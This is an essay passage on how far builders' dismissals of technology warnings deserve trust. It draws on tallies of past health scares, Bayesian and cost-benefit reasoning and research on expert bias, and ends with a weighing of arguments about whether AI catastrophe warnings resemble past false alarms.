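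"Too narrow a definition of risk" covers cases where someone disproved one danger but ignored others. Showing that hair dye does not cause one type of cancer, for instance, does not rule out others. In the trade-off cases, removing one danger would create another. Nitrites in bacon can form substances that cause cancer, but they also prevent botulism, an often fatal form of food poisoning. In 1978 American regulators reduced the permitted amount instead of banning nitrites. Hansen and Tickner reasonably call this good management, though that does not settle how many cancers the old levels caused.

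### The four they accepted

Two of the four accepted cases have little to do with builders, because the feared harm was a natural disease. In 1971 the US Department of Agriculture had more corn planted because it expected a fungus, southern corn leaf blight, to destroy much of the harvest. The blight returned but did far less damage than the year before, probably because of the weather.

The other was swine flu. In January 1976 twelve soldiers at Fort Dix, New Jersey, fell ill with a flu virus similar to the one that killed 40–50 million people in 1918–19, and one died. President Ford decided to vaccinate the whole country. About 40 million people had received the vaccine when officials suspended the programme because of a possible link to Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare nerve disease. By mid-December they had reports of 107 cases and six deaths. The epidemic never came. Vaccination can't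 be the reason, because the virus did not reappear anywhere in the world that winter.

Hansen and Tickner do not think the decision was obviously wrong. They write that every earlier new strain of flu had caused a major epidemic, although a British experiment on six volunteers had suggested that this one was mild. Ralph Nader's Health Research Group, which was better known for issuing warnings, was one of the few groups to call the government alarmist.

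The remaining two cases did involve products. In 1968 American regulators withdrew permission to sell irradiated bacon after animal studies found problems such as fewer surviving offspring, and they approved no new uses until the 1980s. Later reviews found irradiated food safe to eat. Hansen and Tickner limit their verdict to consumers because they found no comparable evidence about the safety of the workers who irradiate the food.

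The last case is saccharin, an artificial sweetener. In 1977 the United States required a warning label on it because it caused bladder cancer in rats. Scientists later found that the mechanism seems not to matter in humans. Hansen and Tickner say nobody could have known this in 1977. If so, a manufacturer who declared saccharin safe that year was lucky. Lieberman and Kwon's publisher would call the same dismissal sound, because it regards cancers in rodents given enormous doses as very weak evidence about people. Historians can't settle that sort of disagreement from a list of outcomes, and they have to settle it before they can say how many dismissals were sound.

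### The lists on the other side

Lieberman and Kwon compiled their list, *A Review of the Greatest Unfounded Health Scares of Recent Times* (1997), for the American Council on Science and Health. The 2004 edition has 27 main entries, from the cranberry scare of 1959 to a scare about farmed salmon in 2003–4. The Council says it chose scares that got wide attention and had run their course. It left out breast implants because that scare was still unresolved, but it included mobile phones, which were unresolved too.

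"Unfounded" is misleading for some of these scares. The Council writes in its introduction that some involved a very small risk that people exaggerated or failed to weigh against the benefits. The Council can therefore count a small but real danger as an unfounded scare while Hansen and Tickner count it as a real risk, even if they agree on the facts. This probably partly explains why Hansen and Tickner accept only 2 of the 28 cases they credit to Lieberman and Kwon.

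The 2007 study's standards also tilt its result. In *Regulatory False Positives*, the risk analyst Cox (2007) praised the idea of testing how often precaution goes wrong, but said the study called many uncertain risks "real" without evidence of harm. He wrote that in some cases it treated a statistical association as a proven cause, and in others it took regulators' deliberately pessimistic assumptions as the true values or relied on an assumption that children swallow contaminated soil. If he is right, these faults are serious because the study required high confidence to call a risk nonexistent, so weak evidence could classify a case as a "real risk" while only strong evidence could classify it as a false positive. Hansen and Tickner concede that other researchers might sort the cases differently, but they remain confident that genuine regulatory false positives are rare.

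Both sides had a position to defend. The Council lists acceptance of the precautionary principle among the errors behind health scares. Hansen and Tickner wrote for a series about ignored warnings, and they suspect that some industry groups use claims of over-regulation as a deliberate strategy. They conclude that false positives are "few and far between as compared to false negatives". Their data can't show this, because nobody tested a similar list of allegedly ignored warnings as strictly as they tested the alleged false alarms. The case studies in the agency's 2001 volume were all examples of ignored warnings.

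Mazur's leanings are less clear. He held a fellowship at Resources for the Future (RFF), the research institute that published his book and the notice of it in *Resources*. Hansen and Tickner cite him among the opponents of the precautionary principle. Yet he found most of the warnings he studied valid, and he had personal reasons to take such warnings seriously. Mazur (1996) recalls in *Why Do We Worry about Trace Poisons?* that doctors shrank his infected tonsils with X-rays in 1944. Decades later, researchers found that this treatment, given to thousands of children, causes thyroid cancer.

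### Why the counts do not conflict

Mazur asked how many publicised health warnings were true. Hansen and Tickner asked how many alleged overreactions were regulatory false positives, meaning they had led to a government rule against a danger that almost certainly did not exist. Not every false warning meets that definition. If regulators had acted on half of Mazur's 13 false warnings, and scientists had later become highly confident of no harm in half of those cases, only about three would count. In fact, Hansen and Tickner credit eight of their cases to Mazur and accept one of them, the corn blight, as a regulatory false positive.

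The requirement for a government rule matters most for judging builders. If regulators also dismiss an alarm, they impose no rule, so the case can't count as a regulatory false positive, however baseless the alarm was. The vaccine against measles, mumps and rubella is the clearest example. In 1998 a study of 12 children suggested that the vaccine might be linked to autism. Large studies found no link, ten of the original paper's authors withdrew their support for its findings in 2004, and health agencies recommended the vaccine throughout. Dismissing the alarm was justified, but Hansen and Tickner list the case under "unregulated alarms".

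But that category also includes the Dalkon Shield, a contraceptive device that injured many of the women who used it, so it is not simply a list of warnings that builders were right to dismiss.

Requiring high confidence excludes more cases. Hansen and Tickner still counted the cranberry scare as undecided after more than fifty years, so time alone does not settle a case. The share of false alarms on their list could range from 5%, if only the four cases they accepted count, to 68%, if everything except the 28 real risks counts. Either figure would describe only warnings that someone had already called false.

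Some verdicts also go out of date. When Hansen and Tickner classed mobile phones as undecided, they noted that most research had been done on analogue phones and that no study of children was complete. Larger studies since then have been mostly reassuring. But even if the cancer warning is eventually shown to be false, it will probably just move to "unregulated alarms", because limits on phone emissions were designed to prevent heating, not cancer. Verdicts can also change in the other direction. In 1950, there was little reason to call the X-ray treatment of children's tonsils dangerous.

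*Health Scares*, a more recent review by MacKrill, Witthöft and colleagues (2023), doesn't give a better rate because it defines a health scare as one whose threat is out of proportion to the real risk, which excludes true warnings. It sorts scares into seven types, including food, vaccines and radiation from technology. Its examples include mobile phones and hormone replacement therapy, but Hansen and Tickner class the link between that therapy and breast cancer as a real risk. The review also includes SARS, but health authorities contained it in 2003 by isolating patients and tracing their contacts, so its limited death toll is poor evidence that people were wrong to be afraid.

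### What the counts leave out

Mazur's study and Hansen and Tickner's both started from alarms that had become public. But Teller's question about igniting the atmosphere was secret when it mattered, and the warning about two-digit dates from Anderson's boss was internal to a bank. Builders also quietly fix many problems they are warned about, and refute other warnings before journalists get involved. If most unpublicised warnings are false, the share of all warnings that prove true could be much lower than Mazur's 58%. Adding 100 warnings of which only 10 were true would reduce his figure to 21%. The share could be higher than 58% if builders mostly keep quiet about warnings that turn out to be right.

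Neither study recorded whether builders dismissed each warning, so neither shows how often dismissals proved right. Mazur's counts of 13 false and 18 true warnings are consistent with different rates, depending on which warnings builders dismissed. If they dismissed all 31, 42% of the dismissals were right. If they dismissed every false warning but only 6 of the true ones, the figure is 68%.

Even a complete tally of dismissed warnings and their outcomes would not show which dismissals were sound and which were lucky. In 1945 the US Public Health Service began adding fluoride to the water of two cities. It planned to compare tooth decay there with other cities for ten years, but gave in to enthusiastic dentists who pressed it to go faster. By 1951 the country's main medical and dental associations were also urging towns to add fluoride, and supporters treated opponents as cranks. Mazur calls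 the health professionals "reckless" because the evidence on safety was little more than crude comparisons between towns with different natural levels of fluoride. He doubts that anyone would approve the plan today on that evidence, although he says there was a more satisfying case for fluoridation's safety by the 1990s. A tally would record this as a dismissal that turned out well, but on Mazur's account the people who made it in 1951 were lucky.

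## What the cases imply about trusting builders

The evidence available at the time often shows whether a single dismissal was sound or lucky. The table compares the eight cases on that basis.

| Case | Who warned | Grounds for dismissal | Outcome | Role of precautions | Sound or lucky |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year 2000 bug | Programmers, consultants, governments | Tests of real systems in 1999; at one bank in 1986, an approved plan | Many small failures, no breakdown | Large for old business software, small for embedded chips | Sound for small businesses, wrong at the bank |
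| Igniting the atmosphere | Teller, a builder | Air loses energy faster than fusion supplies it | No ignition | None | Sound |
| Particle colliders | Wagner and other outsiders | Theory, cosmic rays, old stars | No disaster | None | Sound |
| Recombinant DNA | Berg and other builders, then outside scientists | K-12 survives badly in people | No epidemic | Some, since the rules made a weak strain nearly compulsory | Partly lucky in 1975, sound by late 1977 |
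| Nuclear power | Gofman, Tamplin, the Union of Concerned Scientists | Real releases far below the limits; trust in emergency cooling | Meltdowns, but far fewer deaths than from coal | Probably large, never measured | Sound on routine releases, lucky on cooling |
| Mobile phones | Reynard, later some researchers | Weak photons; research too short to show long-term safety | No clear rise in brain cancer | Small | Sound on Reynard's claim, partly lucky on long-term use |
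| GPT-2 | OpenAI, a builder | Text too poor to misuse, model cheap to copy | No known wave of misuse | Nine months' delay, then none | Sound for GPT-2, not for later models |
| AI disinformation | Politicians, surveyed experts, many AI researchers | Reaching voters is harder than making fakes | No national election known to have changed | Part of the explanation | Sound on deepfakes in 2024, weaker on chatbots |

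The choice of cases flatters builders, and a list that started with asbestos, thalidomide and CFCs would make them look much worse.

Only the physicists were right without qualification, when they dismissed warnings that a nuclear bomb could ignite the atmosphere and that particle colliders could destroy the Earth. In the other cases, whether the builders were right depends on the exact claim, the date or the person.

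### What the sound dismissals had in common

Builders with sound reasons could usually name the step at which the feared process would fail. Hot air would cool before the fire could spread, and K-12 would die out in the human gut. Critics who disagree with such a claim know what to dispute. But the claim rules out the harm only if the harm can't happen without that step. A radio photon is too weak to break DNA, but cancer can start in other ways, so researchers still had to study phone users.

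The builders who were right also had a test that could have proved them wrong. Anderson's survey of Cambridge University could have found a machine that would fail dangerously on 1 January. The mice that swallowed bacteria carrying polyoma DNA could have caught the virus. Harold Price of the Atomic Energy Commission, by contrast, vouched for emergency cooling after it had done badly in tests.

Not every sound dismissal was open to outside checking. Specialists in infectious disease reviewed the evidence on K-12, and any physicist could work through the published argument about black holes, but the calculation about the atmosphere stayed secret until 1979. Outside checks can still catch mistakes and give everyone else a reason to believe the answer. Without one, a member of the public who had heard about the danger in 1945 could not have told whether Bethe was bluffing.

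In *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?*, the philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001) considers how a layperson can choose between two experts whose arguments are too technical to follow. He suggests, among other things, looking at how they handle objections. If one expert answers every objection and the other does not, that is some evidence that the first knows more, although a practised debater can look better informed than he is. Giddings and Mangano do well by this standard, because each stage of their argument about black holes assumed that the previous one had failed.

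Reversible steps helped in a different way, by letting builders proceed on weaker evidence because a mistake does less harm when they can stop. Being able to stop does not make a warning any less likely to be true. The National Institutes of Health relaxed its rules on recombinant DNA gradually and could have tightened them again. OpenAI could have stopped after any of its four releases of GPT-2, though it could not recall a model that people had already downloaded. Nobody could have stopped a burning atmosphere, so the physicists needed a much stronger argument than the critics of GPT-2 did.

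### How much a dismissal should change anyone's mind

Most people who hear that builders have rejected a warning can't check the builders' reasoning, so they know only that the warning was raised and rejected. Bayes' rule, a formula for updating a probability given new evidence, shows how much weight to give the rejection.

The rule is easiest to follow by counting, as in Scientific American's *The paradoxical math of false alarms*. Suppose a disease affects one person in 1,000, and a test always detects it but gives a positive result for 1% of healthy people. Out of 1,000 people, the one who is ill will test positive, and so will about ten who are well. Someone who tests positive therefore has about a 1 in 11 (9%) chance of being ill.

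Warnings can be counted in the same way. Imagine 1,000 of them, of which 580 are valid, the share Mazur found among publicised health warnings. Suppose builders dismiss 90% of the valid warnings and 95% of the false ones. These rates, and all the dismissal rates below, are illustrative, because nobody has measured the real ones. The builders dismiss 522 valid warnings and 399 false ones, or 921 in total, so the chance that a dismissed warning is valid is 522 in 921, about 57%. As a formula, with the upright bar meaning "given that":

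*P(valid | dismissed) = P(valid) × P(dismissed | valid) ÷ P(dismissed)*

*= 0.58 × 0.90 ÷ 0.921 ≈ 0.57*

These builders reject nearly every warning, so their dismissal is weak evidence that this one is wrong. It lowers the probability that the warning is right by about one percentage point.

Suppose other builders also dismiss 95% of false warnings but only 40% of valid ones. They concede the rest, agreeing publicly that the danger is real.

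| Illustrative builders | Valid warnings dismissed, of 580 | False warnings dismissed, of 420 | Chance that a dismissed warning is valid | Chance that a conceded warning is valid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dismiss 90% of valid and 95% of false | 522 | 399 | 57% | 73% |
| Dismiss 40% of valid and 95% of false | 232 | 399 | 37% | 94% |

A dismissal from the more selective builders lowers the probability that a warning is valid from 58% to about 37%. Both groups reject false warnings equally often, so they differ only in how they treat valid ones. A long record of correct dismissals is therefore little reason to trust a builder unless the builder also concedes when a warning is valid. Conceding at random would not help, because a dismissal is informative only if the builder dismisses valid and false warnings at different rates.

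A builder's admission of danger can be more informative than a dismissal. Myers (1998), in *When biased advice is a good thing*, applies political scientist Randall Calvert's model to foreign policy and argues that an unexpected recommendation from a biased adviser alerts a leader to danger in a way that a neutral adviser cannot. Berg provided this kind of evidence when he called for a halt to some of his own field's experiments. The argument holds only if the admission goes against the adviser's interests, which is less clear when an AI company's warning also advertises its product.

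Ten builders who dismiss a warning may provide little more evidence than one if they are repeating each other. Goldman uses Bayes' rule to show that a second expert's agreement adds nothing if he is as likely to follow the first expert when the first is wrong as when the first is right. If two of the selective builders independently dismiss a warning, the probability that it is correct falls to about 20%, but if one repeats the other, it stays at 37%. Physicists who redo a calculation therefore provide more evidence than colleagues who sign a statement.

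### When a precaution is worth its cost

As with tornado warnings, an improbable harm can justify a cheap precaution, and a simple rule shows how cheap it has to be. Call the cost of a precaution C and the loss it would prevent L. Someone who takes the precaution pays C whatever happens. Someone who does nothing loses L with probability p, an average loss of p × L. On average, then, the precaution pays when:

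*p > C ÷ L*

A precaution that costs $1 million and would prevent a $20 million loss is worth taking if the probability of the loss is above 5%. If we assume for simplicity that a valid warning always means the loss will occur, that probability is still 57% after a habitual dismisser rejects the warning and 37% after a selective builder does. Both are well above 5%, so neither dismissal should change the decision. Lowering the probability from 58% to 5% would take evidence about 26 times as likely to appear if the warning is false as if it is valid. A good test can provide evidence that strong, though a builder's opinion rarely will.

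Expensive precautions are harder to justify. At a 10% chance of harm, the $100 billion that Americans spent on the year 2000 bug was worth spending only if it could prevent more than $1 trillion of damage. The rule also applies to each precaution separately, so a bank might have good reason to repair its accounting software but no good reason to test every chip in its lifts.

It can also be sensible to wait if better evidence will arrive soon and acting later will cost little more. Anderson's small business owner could wait, unlike a large bank.

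The rule also shows how an honest builder can make the wrong choice for everyone else. Suppose the builder would pay the whole $1 million for the precaution but bear only a tenth of the $20 million loss. The precaution would then be worth its cost to the builder only if the probability of the loss were above 50%. At 37%, the builder would refuse it even if both sides agreed on the probability, although it would be well worth the cost to society. The calculation is harder for a loss that nobody could recover from, because it is unclear what number to use for L.

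### The case for deferring to builders

Builders usually know much more about the technology than their critics do, and some research on risk supports listening to people with that knowledge. *An Empirical Test of the Relative Validity of Expert and Lay Judgments* (Wright, Bolger and Rowe, 2002) describes an earlier study in which 15 experts estimated the number of deaths each year from various causes more accurately than members of the public did.

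Outsiders also make predictable mistakes, particularly about small doses. *Intuitive Toxicology II* (Slovic, Malmfors and colleagues, 1993) compared a survey of Canadian toxicologists with one of the public. About 75% of the toxicologists disagreed that they would avoid tap water containing even a tiny amount of a carcinogen. The public tended to treat any exposure as harmful, and for 36 of the 38 hazards surveyed, was more likely than the toxicologists to call the risk "high". Most of the public also thought that natural chemicals are less harmful than man-made ones, but 84% of the toxicologists disagreed.

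People outside a field fear some risks more than experts do and others less. Slides from the European Commission (2008) list nuclear power and hazardous waste among the risks the public rates higher, and avian flu, hurricanes and dietary supplements among those it rates lower. Deferring to experts would therefore mean more caution in some cases.

Needless precautions can also do harm, as Germany's early reactor closures did. Someone who always sides with the people giving warnings will cause some of this harm.

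In the debate *Gregory Lewis and Oliver Habryka trusting experts*, Lewis argues that people should move their views towards an idealised expert consensus, after working out which kinds of expert are most relevant. That condition matters for builders because the people who know most about a technology may not know most about its harms, as with the gene splicers at Asilomar. Only 14% of the Canadian toxicologists worked in private industry, so the survey is better evidence for trusting experts than for trusting the companies that sell a product.

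Even well-informed experts may be answering a different question from the one the public is asking. Margolis's *A New Account of Expert/Lay Conflicts of Risk Intuition* describes the prevailing view that experts concentrate on measurable harm, while ordinary people also care whether a risk is voluntary, whether the authorities have earned their trust, and what happens to future generations. Margolis proposes a different explanation, but if the prevailing view is even partly right, a builder's knowledge resolves less of the dispute than it seems to. A nuclear engineer may know the chance of a meltdown better than the plant's neighbors do without having any special authority on whether they should have to accept it.

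### The case against deferring to builders

The evidence that experts judge risks better than laypeople is weaker than most people would expect. In *Differences in Expert and Lay Judgments of Risk*, Rowe and Wright (2001) reviewed the nine studies that had compared the two groups. They found little evidence that experts were more accurate, or even that they judged risks differently after accounting for social and demographic differences. A year later, they and Bolger asked insurance underwriters and university students to judge life-threatening events. Both groups ranked the events quite well, and the researchers questioned whether it makes sense to assume that experts are better at judging the size of a risk. Mizrahi, in *Arguments from Expert Opinion and Persistent Bias*, adds that experts are vulnerable to much the same cognitive biases as novices.

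These comparisons mostly concern everyday dangers, and an underwriter's knowledge of death rates is not much like Bethe's knowledge of nuclear reactions. The comparisons weaken the case for trusting a builder's general feeling that something is safe, but they give little reason to ignore a builder who has done a specific calculation.

A more serious problem is that builders have something to lose. Neil, Malmfors and Slovic (1992), in *Intuitive toxicology*, asked American toxicologists whether we can be reasonably sure that a chemical will cause cancer in people if a study shows that it does in animals. Only 22% of those in industry agreed, compared with 49% of academics and 53% of government employees. In the Canadian survey the gap was smaller, with 42% agreeing in industry and 56% to 58% elsewhere.

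The Canadian survey also asked whether an animal's reaction to a chemical reliably predicts a person's, and between 68% and 72% of each group agreed that it does. The gap appeared only when the question said that the animals had got cancer. A financial bias would produce this pattern, but Slovic and colleagues caution that the groups were small and did different kinds of work. The industry toxicologists may also have been right in some cases, as the history of saccharin shows.

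Medical research has better data on how money affects results. Goldman cites a study of published reports on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of those sponsored by nonprofits reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues, 2017) reviewed 75 papers on drugs and medical devices and found that industry-sponsored studies reported favourable results about 27% more often than others. The usual checks for bias could not explain the difference.

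The effect does not appear everywhere. *Association between funding source, methodological quality and research outcomes* found no significant link between funding and conclusions in 67 trials of infant formula. Conclusions were positive in 80% of the industry-funded trials and 64% of the 11 trials with other known funding, but with so few trials in the second group, a real difference would have been easy to miss.

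Funding may have affected research on phones as well. *Source of Funding and Results of Studies of Health Effects* (Huss, Egger and colleagues, 2006) reviewed 59 experiments that exposed people to phone radiation and measured outcomes such as brain waves, hormones and memory. Four of the 12 studies funded only by industry reported at least one statistically significant effect, compared with nine of the 11 funded by public agencies or charities. This was even though the industry studies reported more outcomes, which should have given them more chances to find an effect by luck. But a change in brain waves isn't necessarily harmful, and Huss and colleagues say they don't know which group of studies was more accurate.

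A builder's financial stake is a reason to demand better evidence, but it does not show that the builder is wrong. *Cellular Phone Use and Risk of Tumors* reports that the phone industry partly funded Interphone, while Hardell's group took no industry money and kept its interviewers from knowing who had cancer. Yet later large cohort studies found relative risks near 1, closer to Interphone's overall result than to Hardell's.

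Career commitment is harder to detect than a payment. Goldman worries most about a bias that a whole field shares, because an outsider who asks for a second opinion will get the same bias. For instance, a research community that competes for funding may habitually overstate its evidence. People who sound alarms can share a bias too if their jobs and reputations depend on the danger.

A survey of AI experts shows how hard it is to separate these influences. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) asked 111 experts whether catastrophic risks from AI are generally overstated, on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Industry staff averaged 3.57 and safety researchers 1.57. Academics averaged 3.27, and most of them presumably had no product to sell, so financial interest may not explain the gap. Most of the safety researchers came from a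 single fellowship programme and may have been unusually worried to begin with. Only about 10% of the people Field contacted replied, and the survey included at most about 18 industry staff and 10 safety researchers.

Ignoring everyone with a stake would throw away much of the available knowledge. Migrow, Park and Squintani (2025), in *The Choice of Political Advisors*, model a leader who can consult a well-informed but biased adviser, a less informed adviser who shares the leader's aims, or both. As the informed adviser's bias grows, the leader may at first do better to consult that adviser alone, because this keeps the advice truthful. The leader does better without the informed adviser only when the bias is large enough.

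A more practical arrangement may be to let builders contribute money and expertise to safety research without controlling it. Fourteen of the phone experiments had mixed funding, from industry and independent sources, and Huss and colleagues rated these the highest in quality. Ten of the 14 reported an effect, a rate much closer to that of publicly funded studies than to that of studies funded by industry alone. This is some evidence for the arrangement, though 14 experiments are too few to prove much.

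## Whether the record applies to AI catastrophe

Some researchers warn that advanced AI could kill everyone, or leave people permanently unable to control their own future. Many people reply that earlier generations feared new technology too. The venture capitalist Sarah Guo told a New York Times conference that people had once expected trains, electricity and other inventions to end the world. The argument behind this reply has two premises and a conclusion:

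1. Past alarms about technology were mostly false.
2. The alarm about AI is the same kind of alarm.
3. Therefore the alarm about AI is probably false.

The conclusion is reasonable if both premises are true, so the dispute is about the premises.

### Two careful versions

Ben Landau-Taylor gives the fullest history of fears that technology would end civilisation in Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* (2026). He finds no popular fear of this kind until after the First World War. In the 1860s some intellectuals worried that coal would run out, but the public hardly noticed. By 1932 the fear was widespread, and the former prime minister Stanley Baldwin told the British Parliament that air power would wipe out European civilisation in the next war. Bombers did destroy cities in the Second World War, but the war killed about 7% of Europe's people, roughly the same share as the Thirty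 Years' War in the seventeenth century. Since then people have feared radioactive fallout, overpopulation, exhausted resources, pollution, nuclear winter and an uninhabitably hot planet.

Landau-Taylor thinks these fears follow a pattern. Careful thinkers describe something that would end civilisation if it went far enough. Some of them then tell a vivid story in which it happens within a decade or two, and journalists and film-makers repeat the story without the caveats. The public waits twenty or thirty years and loses interest. He thinks the argument usually fails when it moves from "possible in principle" to "happening soon". For AI, he cites a 2020 forecast by the researcher Ajeya Cotra. To simplify the analysis, she assumed what she admitted was a "relatively unrealistic path".

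He says people should judge each prediction on its technical merits, and he does not conclude that the AI alarm is false. He also says civilisation is surely closer to destroying itself than it was in 1918. But he thinks the demand for stories about catastrophe is so strong that readers should insist on an argument with no missing steps. This is reasonable advice, and a weaker claim than Guo's version.

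Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, whose doubts about election deepfakes held up well in 2024, make a different case in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025). They use "normal" to mean comparable to electricity or the internet, which took decades to change the world. Electricity barely affected productivity statistics for nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison opened his first central power station, because factory owners had to redesign their buildings and retrain their workers before it saved them much.

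Narayanan and Kapoor expect mistakes to slow the spread of AI too, especially where mistakes are dangerous. The health software company Epic sold hospitals a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It looked accurate in the company's own tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. It relied partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which made it less useful as a warning. If AI spreads slowly, people will have time to find such faults. They also reject the usual idea of superintelligence as incoherent, and argue that people can keep control of AI without drastic new laws or technical breakthroughs.

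The word "normal" misled some readers. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* explains that "AI as Technology" would have been a better title in an ideal world, but it would not have made clear that the argument was against people who treat AI as an exception.

### Whether past alarms were false

The first premise is doubtful for technology warnings in general. Mazur judged 18 of 31 health warnings valid, and Hansen and Tickner accepted only four of 88 alleged false alarms as real ones. The blogger Scott Alexander objects that people who make the argument from past panics choose examples that support it. They can list harmless things that people once feared, and an opponent can list things that people feared too little, such as tobacco and leaded petrol, but neither list shows which mistake is more common.

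The premise looks stronger if it covers only predictions that civilisation will end, because civilisation has not ended. But even the predictions Landau-Taylor cites failed for different reasons. Critics could refute the fear that "cobalt bombs" would make the whole planet lethally radioactive, because weather spreads fallout too unevenly. The mass famine that the zoologist Paul Ehrlich predicted for the 1970s did not happen in that decade. The evidence on nuclear winter is more indirect, because nobody has observed the smoke from a hundred burning cities. Landau-Taylor points instead to the 1991 Gulf War, when smoke from burning oil wells did not rise as modellers had predicted.

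Pollution is a poor example of a false alarm. Landau-Taylor writes that the normal operation of industry could solve it, but also that most wealthy countries made companies install the necessary equipment in the 1970s. His list of solved problems includes replacing CFCs, even though the chemists who warned about them were right. Both cases fit the preparedness paradox, in which a warning looks mistaken because people acted on it and prevented the harm. The warning about nuclear war cannot be judged false yet, because the weapons still exist.

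Guo's examples do not belong in this narrower group. Victorian doctors speculated that the jolting of trains could drive passengers mad, and New Yorkers demanded that companies bury their electric wires after a lineman died on them in public in 1889. These were fears of local harm, and the one about wires was justified. It is hard to find any serious argument from the time that trains or electricity would end the world.

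### Whether AI is the same kind of case

The economist Tyler Cowen has argued that nobody could foresee the effects of fire or the printing press, but it was still good that people went ahead with them. Alexander replies in *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy* that uncertainty about a technology is no reason to expect it to turn out well. He gives the example of astronomers seeing a huge alien ship approaching, where not knowing what would happen would not reassure anyone.

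Alexander then shows how easily people can pick a base rate that suits them. Perhaps a hundred major inventions have appeared since farming began, and none killed humanity, so the risk from a new one seems close to zero. But he also says that a more intelligent human species has replaced an older one about a dozen times, which suggests that the risk from creating something more intelligent is close to 100%. People on the forum LessWrong call trading such comparisons "reference class tennis".

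Neither comparison is very good. Early humans did not build their successors, and an older species may have gradually evolved into a newer one instead of being killed off by it. The fear about AI is largely of systems that can make plans, which fire and the printing press could not do.

Someone who can't decide between the two comparisons should give some weight to each. Suppose she is 90% sure that AI is like earlier inventions, with a 0.1% chance of catastrophe. She thinks there is a 10% chance that it is something new, and that the risk would then be 30%. Her overall estimate is:

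*(0.9 × 0.001) + (0.1 × 0.3) ≈ 0.031*

That is about 3%, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility that the comparison with earlier inventions is wrong, much as the risk from colliders depended mainly on whether the safety argument was flawed. The good record of past inventions is therefore reassuring only to someone who is already almost certain that AI is comparable to those inventions.

Narayanan and Kapoor's comparison is better than a bare list of inventions because they give a reason for it, slow adoption. *AI Is Not Normal Technology*, a reply on LessWrong, objects that gradual effects at first would not show that AI is continuous with past technologies. The objection is fair, and the two have since limited their argument. They write in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026) that slow adoption explains why jobs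 should change slowly but does not protect anyone from misuse. A criminal can use a new model on the day it comes out, though a company may need years to reorganise its work around AI. Narayanan and Kapoor's optimism about misuse depends on whether defenders can keep up with attackers.

People who take the AI alarm seriously also point to the experts who share it. When outsiders feared that the Large Hadron Collider would destroy the Earth, physicists could explain in detail why it would not. AI researchers have not reached a similar agreement that AI is safe. Alexander cites a survey in which the median researcher seemed to put the chance of AI causing human extinction at 5–10%. Landau-Taylor dismisses such surveys because many guesses about an unprecedented event are still only guesses. He is right that building AI systems does not train anyone to forecast their effects over decades, but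 the survey does show that the field has not ruled out the danger.

Earlier warnings also had strong expert support. Scientists from the atomic bomb project founded the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, which set its "Doomsday Clock" at seven minutes to midnight in 1947. Berg and the others who called a halt to some recombinant DNA experiments were leaders of their field, and their fear of an epidemic from K-12 was a false alarm. Evidence about how K-12 behaves in the gut settled that question, but nobody can yet run a comparable test on an AI system far more capable than today's.

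### Warnings that always come early

Critics also say that the people warning about AI have already been wrong several times, because they urged caution about earlier models that turned out to be harmless. Alexander responds in Astral Codex Ten Podcast (2024), a reading of one of his posts, with a hypothetical patient who wants to take 100 milligrams of an experimental drug. His doctor warns that it may not be safe, but he takes it and is fine. The same thing happens at 250 and 500 milligrams. The patient decides that the doctor is a fraud, so he takes 1,000 milligrams and dies.

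Alexander is right that a warning that something "might happen now" has not failed just because it didn't happen this time, but the safe doses are still evidence. Suppose the doctor thinks there is a 10% chance that the drug is harmless at any dose up to 1,000 milligrams, and spreads the other 90% evenly over ten steps of 100 milligrams. Each step then has a 9% chance of being the first lethal one.

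| Steps survived | Chance that some dose up to 1,000 mg is lethal | Chance that the next step is lethal |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 9% |
| 5 | 82% | 16% |
| 9 | 47% | 47% |

Each safe dose makes it a little more likely that the drug is harmless. But it also leaves fewer doses that could be the lethal one, so the next dose becomes more dangerous. The patient has some reason to doubt the doctor's general view of the drug, but not to feel safer about the next dose.

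The calculation works because the doctor committed herself to a limit, so she is wrong if the patient survives 1,000 milligrams. If she kept moving the limit, to 2,000 and then 4,000, no result could count against her. Landau-Taylor makes this complaint about AI. He says the most careful writers talk only of possible scenarios, so they are "never publicly proven wrong" when the disaster fails to appear. For example, the 2025 scenario *AI 2027* had to add a note explaining that 2027 was only its most likely year for the arrival of human-level AI, and that its median estimates ran from 2028 to 2032. Eliezer Yudkowsky, the best-known person to warn of extinction, avoids giving dates.

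A warning with no date may still be true. An earthquake will hit San Francisco one day, although nobody can say when. But geologists can support that forecast with measurements of the fault, while someone who warns of an AI catastrophe without a date has no track record and little direct evidence. It is reasonable to give that person's confidence less weight and to ask what we should expect to see before the catastrophe if the warning is right. Optimists should also say what they expect to see, and Narayanan and Kapoor say they tried to make predictions that could show whether AI is behaving like a normal technology.

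### Survivors' bias

However dangerous the past was, anyone who studies it will find that humanity survived. In 2010 Milan Ćirković, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom called the histories that nobody survives to observe the "anthropic shadow", and argued that ignoring them makes people underestimate the risk of catastrophe.

Their main example can be illustrated with 1,000 planets that have intelligent life, each with a 50% chance of a supervolcanic eruption in some period. Life has a 10% chance of surviving an eruption. On average, 500 planets have no eruption, and life survives on 50 of the other 500. That leaves 550 planets with observers, of which only 50 have an eruption in their past. The observers therefore see a rate of about 9%, when the real chance was 50%, or 5.5 times as high. *Evolutionary Catastrophes and the Goldilocks Problem* (2007) calls this kind of ratio the "anthropic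 overconfidence parameter" and says that inferences from the past become rather useless when it is much greater than 1.

*Don't Be Comforted by Failed Apocalypses*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that failed predictions of doom should not comfort us, because we can only laugh at doomsayers in worlds where they were wrong.

In *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, the philosopher Thomas (2024) argues that this is a mistake. He accepts that survivors of a dangerous period will tend to have seen few eruptions, but the argument leaves out their survival, which is also evidence. If the chance of an eruption had been 1%, about 991 of the 1,000 planets would have survived the period, compared with 550 if the chance had been 50%. Over ten periods, 91% of the safer planets would survive, compared with about 0.25% of the more dangerous ones. People who are alive after a long time therefore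 have good reason to think that eruptions are rare.

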